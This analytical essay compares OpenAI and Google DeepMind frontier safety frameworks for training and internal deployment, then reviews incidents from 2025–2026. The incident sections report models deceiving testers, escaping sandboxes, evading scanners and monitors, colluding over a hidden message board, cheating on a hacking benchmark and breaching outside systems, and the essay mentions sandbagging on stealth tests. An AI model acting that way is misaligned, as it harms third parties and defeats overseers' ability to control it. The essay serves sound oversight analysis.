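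The rule also gives a different set of people the power to stop work. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the Preparedness Framework, senior leaders weigh written reports before a deployment. The 30-minute limit is far better suited than that review to an agent that is already doing something it shouldn't.

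OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers, which is a substantial commitment for a company short of computing power. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all frontier RL runs and evaluations, as well as its own staff's use of Codex.

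Monitoring doesn't replace evaluation, however, because it can reveal that a model tried to leave its sandbox but not whether the model could design a weapon if asked.

### Safety documentation before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, it said, developers would produce full safety cases, like those for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that each new level of AI capability would make them hard to write rigorously.

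The word "continues" means that developers would have to make the case for safety partway through training, when they can still change the run or abandon it. Version 2 has no such requirement below the Critical level. But OpenAI wrote "should be required" rather than "is required", and described the details as initial guidelines.

Some of those details would make test results grounds for stopping a run. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommended that developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for this. In the o3 run, the rate of remarks about being tested reached 20.6%. A 10% threshold would have halted the run or at least forced a discussion, while a 25% threshold would have had no effect. The value of the recommendation therefore depends on the threshold each developer would choose for itself.

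Within two months, OpenAI was describing part of this as its own practice. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI says it has "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements delay releases. This is firmer than the September statement, although "processes such as safety cases" could range from a short memo to the rigorous argument that OpenAI had called an aspiration.

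### The three-stage review

The same post describes the safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates both the model and the safeguards to judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

The three-stage system would close most of the gap in version 2. Suppose a new model reaches the High level in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI wants its researchers to use it but doesn't plan to release it. The framework's list requires only security controls. Under the three-stage system, the model must also pass a review before it starts practical work. A chat model that version 2 might not cover at all must pass the review too, since OpenAI doesn't limit it to agents or to models near a threshold.

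The framework's weak point is the boundary between research and internal deployment. The research stage includes using models in a sandbox, as well as training and testing them. An agent with write access to OpenAI's main code repository has clearly left that stage. But an agent could also spend weeks in a sandbox running experiments that determine how OpenAI trains its next model. This would be practical work, since OpenAI would use the results. Because it happens in a sandbox, though, the team could plausibly call it research and put off the review.

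The monitoring rules also apply in the research stage, so they would cover such an agent. But monitoring is better at catching an attempted break-in than a slightly misleading experimental result, and a misaligned model could do lasting damage by biasing the research on its successor.

It is also unclear how much the stage review strengthens the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI says the review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's safety committee. Version 2 requires the group to review the reports on every deployment within the framework's scope, and the November post presumably doesn't remove that duty. But whoever carries out the stage review could apparently approve a model outside that scope without consulting the group.

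OpenAI has at least made it easier to carry out a decision to stop. IT之家 reports that a "Control Room" can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

### Whether the new rules are part of the framework

OpenAI evidently plans to write at least some of this into a new framework. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Free Press Journal noted that much of the existing document dates from 2023, and that OpenAI was adding safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones when it scaled up post-training. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. As of late November, it does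 not appear to have published either the rewrite or the training framework.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework as the basis for the finding.

This isn't necessarily a breach. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and version 2 doesn't say where OpenAI must specify the safeguards that allow development of a Critical model to continue. The company set out safeguards for critical capabilities in the post about Astra, and it can argue that this was enough. But a framework is supposed to set the standard in advance, so that the company can't adjust it to suit a model it already has. OpenAI appears to have set its Critical standard for cybersecurity when it already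 had a model the standard would apply to.

The monitoring requirement, the safety documentation and the stage reviews are therefore company practices that OpenAI has described publicly but can change without revising the Preparedness Framework. They aren't in the May text of the Frontier Governance Framework either, so OpenAI's promise to publish and explain material changes to that document within 30 days doesn't cover them.

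Formal adoption would not bind OpenAI very tightly. Its leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after the Safety Advisory Group reviews them, so the people who could drop a practice could also remove it from the framework. Formal adoption would mainly make others more likely to notice. A reader can compare two versions of a framework, but can't easily tell that a company has quietly stopped doing something it described in a blog post. Employees would also have clearer grounds for complaint, because OpenAI's promise to investigate violations applies to the framework and may not cover departures from a blog post.

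OpenAI has a reasonable argument for waiting to add a formal clause. It says the training guidelines reflect what it has learned so far, and it expects them to change. The monitoring rule has already expanded since August, so a clause written then would soon have been out of date. But OpenAI could adopt a general rule now, such as requiring a safety review before any model starts practical work, and leave the technical details to guidelines that it can change more often.

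### Four outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements that give outsiders a view of how it trains models and uses them internally. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", where its framework is weakest. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

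| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models and training checkpoints |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run |
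| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks, with selected unreleased models and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training runs | Researchers based at OpenAI, who report mainly to its own staff |

METR can sample checkpoints from across the training run and choose what to look for, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Apollo has a broader assignment and will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Under Version 2, OpenAI commits to outside evaluation only when it decides that a deployment warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available.

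In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Critics compare the agreements with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

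This restriction matters because an assessor who studies only the material it requested can easily miss a problem it didn't know to ask about. Employees know which tests their colleagues distrust and which warnings were ignored, but they are less likely to say so if the company must be told about the conversation first.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for getting formal statements about things they learn informally. Apollo cannot publish a finding based on an informal conversation unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

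Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they had to negotiate, given what Altman had promised, and got no good answer. The three have reason to be critical of OpenAI, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach and know how such arrangements work in practice.

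The criticism seems right about the pledge. People with no access to Slack, limited contact with staff and contracts lasting a few weeks or months have far less access than an employee. The assessments still have some value, though. METR can discover that a checkpoint behaves badly without reading Slack, and thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors, though he objects to the terms.

He also points out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could learn a great deal about a training run without asking whether the team wrote the safety documentation before continuing the run, or whether someone reviewed the model before staff began to use it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin another assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, that would include information on how test results influence decisions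 to release a model. That would give an outsider a closer view of OpenAI's decisions, but only those about release. Under the current terms, Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

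## Google DeepMind's framework: safety case reviews for large-scale internal deployment

Under Anthropic's policy, the analysis of an internal model usually comes after staff have started using it. Google DeepMind's framework requires a review before internal use if the model has reached certain capability levels and the planned use is risky enough. The weak point is that Google DeepMind's only firm commitment to check whether a new model has reached those levels is to do so before releasing it outside Google.

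### The version in force

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework on its website, from 1.0 to 3.1. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), and it appears to remain in force.

Version 3.0 of the framework, released on 22 September 2025, introduced safety case reviews for "large scale internal deployments". Version 3.1 kept the reviews but replaced "large scale" with "high-risk".

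### When Google DeepMind tests a checkpoint

In the glossary of version 3.1, Google DeepMind explains that "model" may refer to a checkpoint or version of a model. It treats two checkpoints as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The company says it carries out its risk management process on various checkpoints throughout development, "as appropriate".

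Those two words let the company choose the timing. The firm trigger is the first external deployment of a new frontier model, before which Google DeepMind conducts a "critical capability assessment", its full examination of how close the model is to a dangerous level of capability.

Google first gives later versions of the same model a lighter check. When a post-training run ends, it compares various checkpoints with the last one that was fully assessed. It looks at general benchmark scores and facts such as the model's size and origin, and may add short automated versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google requires a new full assessment only if it plans to deploy the version externally, the version is materially more capable, and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk.

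This is a sensible way to deal with gradual change, and even an RL stage that uses only 5% more computation triggers a check. But the check comes at the end of the run, so it doesn't cover an agent that is already using tools halfway through. General benchmarks could also miss a model that has become much better at hacking and only slightly better at everything else. The short tests for dangerous capabilities would be more likely to catch that, but they are optional.

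Google DeepMind's rule on testing has become firmer in wording but narrower in scope. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote only that "we intend" to test regularly, but this applied whether or not it planned to release a model. In version 3.0, it replaced "intend to" with "conduct", but tied the assessment to a model's first external deployment. That version also gave the end of a pretraining run as an example of when Google DeepMind might check a model's general capabilities, whereas version 3.1 mentions only post-training.

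### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind still uses early-warning evaluations with a safety buffer. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power so that the results show what a finished system could do. They also set an alert threshold below the dangerous level, which warns them when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

The longer the wait until the next assessment, the further below the dangerous level the alert has to be set. Suppose a score of 90 on some test corresponds to the dangerous level, and each month of development adds about 5 points. The alert then has to come at 75 or lower if the next assessment is three months away, and at 50 or lower if it is eight months away.

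Google DeepMind once had a three-month interval between assessments, which it could use to calculate how early an alert needs to come. The date of the next assessment now depends on release plans and on whether anyone judges a change to be material, so the necessary lead time is hard to determine. The glossary places the alert "marginally earlier" than the Critical Capability Level, which may be too late for a model that stays inside the company for most of a year.

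For AI research, an alert can come from evidence of how much the company's models are speeding up its own work, as well as from test scores. The company argues that outsiders might try harder than its testers to get weapons advice out of a model, but are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. This seems right, and using this evidence avoids relying only on tests that may have become too easy for its models. The drawback is that the evidence only becomes available after some internal use.

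When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind will analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. In version 2.0 of the framework, the plan could include pausing further development. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a pause. Under version 3.1, the plan may instead be to move the threshold, if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. Moving the threshold is reasonable if the original was too cautious, but it is also the easiest response for a team that wants to continue development.

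The framework gives models in training some protection from theft. Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind considers the risk of developing it further acceptable only if security is adequate. For the levels covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which may include dedicated teams to detect insider threats and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. It recommends stronger security for models that can automate AI research.

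Google DeepMind can depart from these recommendations if it judges its security adequate for other reasons, such as matching the security other companies apply to similar models. If every company used that test, one company's weak security could justify another's. The company also says the whole industry has to adopt the highest security level it recommends.

### From "large-scale" to "high-risk"

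The first version of Google DeepMind's framework mentioned internal use briefly, listing automated monitoring and logging of "large-scale internal deployments" among its illustrative safeguards. Version 2.0 required a safety case review only before general availability, meaning a public release without significant restrictions on users. Staff and selected customers could therefore use a model before that review was due.

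Flynn, King and Dragan explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that Google DeepMind extended the reviews to internal use in Version 3.0 because developers are likely to use models that are very good at AI research to help make other AI systems.

| Version | Rule for internal deployment | Levels it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Monitoring and logging of large-scale use, as one illustrative option | Not specified |
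| 2.0, February 2025 | No review; automated monitoring in high-stakes deployments | Exploratory levels for deceptive models |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Approval of a safety case before large-scale use | Machine-learning research and development |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Approval of a risk assessment before high-risk use, with a safety case at Critical Capability Levels | Machine-learning research and development, and a lower level for misalignment |

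Google DeepMind did not define "large scale" in version 3.0, so it could have meant the number of employees, the number of agents or the amount of computing power. A single agent with write access to the training code might have escaped review, as with OpenAI's use of the term.

Version 3.1 defines high-risk internal deployments as releases to Google employees "for use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research.

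This is a clear improvement, because a use's potential to enable severe harm is a better test than how many people have access. Someone at Google still has to judge that potential. An agent that edits training code overnight would probably count, even if it is the only one and the team calls the work a trial, but a researcher asking a checkpoint about one bug would not.

### Which models need a review

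The full requirement, including a safety case, applies to two levels for machine-learning research and development. A model reaches one of them, the automation level, if it can fully do the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean a single team or every team, and a review would come much sooner under the first reading.

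A more serious problem is that, since version 3.0, the acceleration level has covered only a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, with no figure for how much. Version 1.0 covered a model that "could" significantly accelerate AI research if a leading lab deployed it widely. Version 2.0 covered one that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

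Read literally, the current acceleration level applies to a model only after someone has used it to speed up AI research. But the review is supposed to come before high-risk internal deployment, and Google DeepMind gives automating AI research as an example of such a deployment. The company may therefore learn that a review was needed only after the model is already being used in this way. An alert threshold could give earlier notice, and Google DeepMind might treat a model that was about to cross the level as if it already had. This would have been unnecessary under the earlier wording, which used "could".

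Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. One, for "stealth and situational awareness", covers a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. In version 3.0, a nearly identical level was "illustrative only". The company now says it will periodically assess the risk from such a model, taking high-risk internal use into account, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable.

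The safeguards might include monitoring the model's written reasoning. But Google DeepMind can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies, which is as hard to show as OpenAI's claims about a model's values.

Version 3.0 had a higher level for models that could undermine control even while the company monitored their reasoning, but left the response to "future work". Version 3.1 has no equivalent. A model that had learned to evade such monitoring, but wasn't good enough at AI research to reach the other levels, would stay at the lower level and would not need a safety case. Removing the higher level therefore removes a warning that the company might one day need.

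The misuse levels don't require a review before internal use. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. This is reasonable for biological weapons, for the same reasons as at Anthropic and OpenAI, but less so for cyberattacks, where the model itself could be the attacker. If Google used a model that had passed the cyber level to build internal security infrastructure, the company's definition would make this a high-risk internal deployment, but the cyber level wouldn't require anyone to approve it. A model that capable might well reach the stealth level too, and the review would then apply. OpenAI's clause on High cyber models deals with the problem more directly.

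### Finding out before the work starts

For a model that has reached one of the research levels, high-risk internal deployments "take place only after" the appropriate part of Google's governance has judged the remaining risk acceptable. But this rule depends on Google knowing that the model has reached the level, and the only fixed deadline for finding out is the first external deployment.

Suppose a new model finishes post-training on 1 March. Researchers start using it to automate their experiments on 5 March, and Google plans to release it on 1 June. The full assessment, completed on 28 May, shows that the model can do the work of an entire research team. The framework required a safety case review before 5 March, so staff have used the model for 12 weeks without one. If Google had never planned a release, it might not have done the assessment.

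Google DeepMind may well test its models before staff use them for research. Its promise to manage risk throughout development is one reason to do so, and an alert from the previous model would be another. The company could remove doubt about this by requiring a full assessment before the first high-risk internal deployment as well as before the first external one.

Under a footnote to version 3.1, Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as access for a few trusted testers, if it judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level. The same approach would work for a small internal trial and would be quicker than a complete set of tests.

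The exemption depends on what counts as low risk. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google first released Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, while voluntarily giving the US government early access. This is similar in size to the small, private release the glossary describes, but Google also claimed that Argon had a leading ability to find critical flaws in software. A small group can do a lot of damage with such a model, even by accident, so the size of a deployment is no better a measure of risk outside the company than inside it.

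### Who approves, and how firm the promises are

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three councils that might approve a response plan, including its AGI Safety Council. Since version 3.0, it has said only that an "appropriate governance function" approves deployments. Version 3.1 added a one-paragraph section on governance, which states that Google clearly allocates responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems. The section does not specify whose approval an employee needs or whether the approver also runs the project.

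*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the governance section "thin" and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. It still considers the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the new tracked levels and the stronger security standard. The criticism of the governance section seems fair, because Anthropic and OpenAI also leave the decision to their own leaders but at least say who those leaders are.

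The wording of version 3.1 varies in strength from one duty to the next:

| Duty | Firmest wording | Looser wording |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate | "We conduct" a full assessment before a new model's first external deployment | "As appropriate" for checkpoints during development |
| To safeguard | Extra safeguards "will be applied" if a stealthy model's internal use is too risky without them | "We recommend" a security level for each Critical Capability Level |
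| To decide | High-risk internal deployments "take place only after" approval, for models at the relevant levels | Google "may" update its risk assessments after deployment |
| To publish | None | "We aim to share" information with governments |

Even Google DeepMind's aim to inform governments applies only if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If Google DeepMind approves a safety case for an internal model, it has presumably concluded that the risk is no longer unmitigated, so it need not tell governments or the public about the model. This is the largest difference from Anthropic's policy, which can require a public analysis of an internal model but doesn't require approval before each use.

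In version 2.0, Google DeepMind warned that it might adopt the protocols only if other companies did the same. The company made its promise less conditional in version 3.0 by removing that warning, but it still says that some of its safeguards will do society little good unless the whole industry applies them.

### What Google DeepMind does in practice

Google DeepMind publishes more than its framework requires. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared in November 2025, two months after version 3.0 of the framework, and already used that version's four main areas of risk and its exploratory approach to misalignment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to safety for that model on 13 October, 13 days after the restricted release.

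These publications accompany products. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a comparable report on a model that only its staff use, whereas Anthropic has done so for Model 2. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any internal deployment has gone through the review introduced in September 2025. None may have needed it, if no model has reached the relevant levels.

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, gives better evidence of how the company might argue that a model is safe to use internally. It describes tests of two abilities that a model would need in order to scheme successfully: working out facts about its deployment and reasoning its way around oversight. If a model fails the tests, the paper argues, it very likely can't scheme successfully, whatever its goals. The paper shows how to build such a safety case for Gemini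 models.

An advantage of the approach is that it does not require knowing the model's goals. Testers could also apply it to a checkpoint before staff get access. Its weakness is sandbagging, since a model with enough of these abilities could recognise the test and fail on purpose. The argument also no longer holds once models pass the tests, after which the company has to rely on controls.

Google DeepMind has started to describe such controls for agents inside the company. @IT's *Googleは社内のエージェントを「脅威」と見なす* (2026) reports on DeepMind's "AI control roadmap", under which the company treats internal agents as possible insider threats. Other AI systems monitor the agents and can block an action in real time. An agent starts with limited permissions and gets more as the company confirms that it behaves safely.

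The roadmap treats an agent as potentially misaligned from the start, whereas the framework requires extra safeguards only if Google DeepMind finds that the model has reached the stealth level or one of the research levels. The roadmap is therefore more useful when Google DeepMind hasn't yet tested a model, or has tested it and underestimated what it can do. But version 3.1 of the framework doesn't require the roadmap's controls, so a team could give an untested agent broad permissions on its first day without breaking the framework's rules on internal deployment.

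## What happened before release in 2025 and 2026

Events since May 2025 have partly tested the frameworks. Several companies have disclosed problems with models they were still training, testing or using only internally. A capability threshold worked roughly as intended for GPT-6 Astra, when OpenAI found a dangerous ability during development and restricted the model. In most of the other cases, the problem was what the model tended to do, how well its sandbox contained it, or how quickly people responded, so a rule tied to capability would probably have made little difference.

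### An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 to test for scheming. According to the system card published with the model that May, the checkpoint deceived people so often when deception was useful to it that Apollo advised against deploying it either publicly or inside the company. Apollo had staged the test situations and thought the model's attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic linked the behaviour to a wider problem with the checkpoint, which followed harmful instructions in its system prompt too readily, and said it had largely corrected this before release.

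Anthropic's policy at the time required an argument about misalignment only once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The policy did not require Anthropic to have Apollo test the model or to follow Apollo's advice. Anthropic asked for the test anyway and got the result while it could still change the model.

Apollo's advice also covered use by staff. If Anthropic had waited for the finished model before consulting Apollo, it would have had no outside warning about giving the checkpoint to its own researchers.

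### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

By May 2026 OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model, monitored its behavior, and then withdrew access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, explains why it did so.

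When earlier models ran into a restriction, they usually stopped and went back to the user. This model often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal test, it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it.

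In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome.

OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then restored limited access. In a replay of a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. That judgment seems generous, because one of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

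OpenAI's framework covers internal agents that represent a substantial advance, as this model presumably did. The company's pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour, and running more tests of the same kind before internal use might not have helped. OpenAI found the problem because it started with few users and kept monitoring the model, which is a good argument for continuing a safety review after staff get access. The public heard about the withdrawal several weeks after the model was back in use.

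### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case began during training in May and June 2026, when OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on several research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls one of them Internal Model 1 and describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. In many of the training tasks, the agents were not supposed to have internet access or any way to contact one another, but they found both through a software service they shared.

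| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another during training, then reached the internet | A team noticed both kinds of activity in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' messages |
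| 8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access, now during cybersecurity tests | Had restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not connect its agents with the breach |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster | Received a security alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to the breach, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

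Hugging Face reported the attack three days before OpenAI received the 19 July alert that exposed it. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. About eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access and the 19 July alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

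The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, so they looked for answers on other people's systems.

Most of them had already obtained the string by cheating. They had read a public description of the test and believed the grader would also check how they found the string. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

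METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, reviewed the records in August. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. At least one agent had doubts but went ahead after another posted an authorisation it had no authority to give.

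OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had both become more common over a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. OpenAI says the training reinforced the probing, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in the July tests. The pattern resembles the rise in o3's remarks about being tested, but this behaviour was plainly harmful. A search of the training records in June could have found it.

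OpenAI was running ExploitGym to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need once deployed. The breach therefore happened during the kind of evaluation that frameworks call for. To measure ability, OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections that its customers' models have. The framework's clause on misalignment did not clearly apply to tests.

Judging the model's ability correctly might still have helped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal deployment, which it considered the riskiest work; the July tests fell outside both.

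Sol agents also took part, copying some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had already rated Sol High in cybersecurity, so reaching the same rating again would not have prevented this. OpenAI estimates that the system prompt and other software around the public ChatGPT product can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. If that is even roughly right, a company can learn little from the version customers use about how the bare model will behave in the company's own research clusters.

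OpenAI quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, delayed its frontier RL runs, and tightened its rules for monitoring and isolation. It has called the incident a "warning shot".

### Escapes during tests at other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

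Meta followed in early August. A model it was developing had hacked a third party's system over the internet because an independent company helping to test the model had made a configuration mistake. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) describes the incident. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos had created fake online identities to press people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project.

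By 19 August every major AI company had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That would include Google, but Google doesn't appear to have published anything as detailed as OpenAI's account of July.

A capability threshold would not have fixed a misconfigured test. A model has to be fairly good at hacking to do much damage when someone leaves a connection open, but these companies were testing the models because they expected them to be good at hacking. None of the three frameworks covered earlier requires a company to check its sandbox before such a test, and a contractor's sandbox is even harder for the developer to check.

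Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The claim was awkward because Anthropic had disclosed three breaches less than three weeks earlier. Anthropic could fairly reply that a misconfigured test is a different fault from a misaligned model, but a better-aligned model might have noticed that it was attacking a real organisation and stopped. By the end of August, Anthropic had itself paused and resumed its external cybersecurity tests on unreleased models.

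### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after tests over the previous few days, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

This case best fits the theory behind capability thresholds because OpenAI acted while the model was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time an AI company publicly slowed a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

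The framework calls for a halt to development until safeguards for the Critical level are specified, but OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August specified those safeguards, and that work that already met the controls could continue. This reading seems fair, but it leaves much of the decision to the company.

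OpenAI took another 25 days to reach a firm conclusion. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on the new test and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and Astra broke into both.

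On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model. If OpenAI had waited for that designation before adding any restrictions, staff could have kept using Astra under the old controls for most of August. A trigger that applies when a company can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold is much more useful during development than one that requires proof that it has.

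The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had also paused RL on its latest models for two weeks to make its research systems more secure after the Hugging Face breach. It restarted its largest planned RL run on 28 August, four days before the designation, so it had been waiting for new safety and security requirements rather than a final rating. In a separate statement, OpenAI said the pause carried out its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

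OpenAI intended to release Astra, so it would have had to evaluate the model eventually. It had no plan to release Internal Model 1, and it misjudged that model's ability. This compares only two models, but the difference is what one would expect if release plans largely determine how carefully a company assesses a model.

### The training run of 20 September

Six weeks after the Astra announcement, an agent in another OpenAI training run got onto the internet. Its task was to identify who wrote a blog post, using biographical details and clues from the post. It was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent's searches failed, so it tested its network access and found a gap in the filtering, which it used to question a public chatbot. After a test question about the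 capital of France, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked for further ways to get online.

The Tribune reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run then continued for roughly two and a half hours. It should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts applied here, staff missed it by about two hours.

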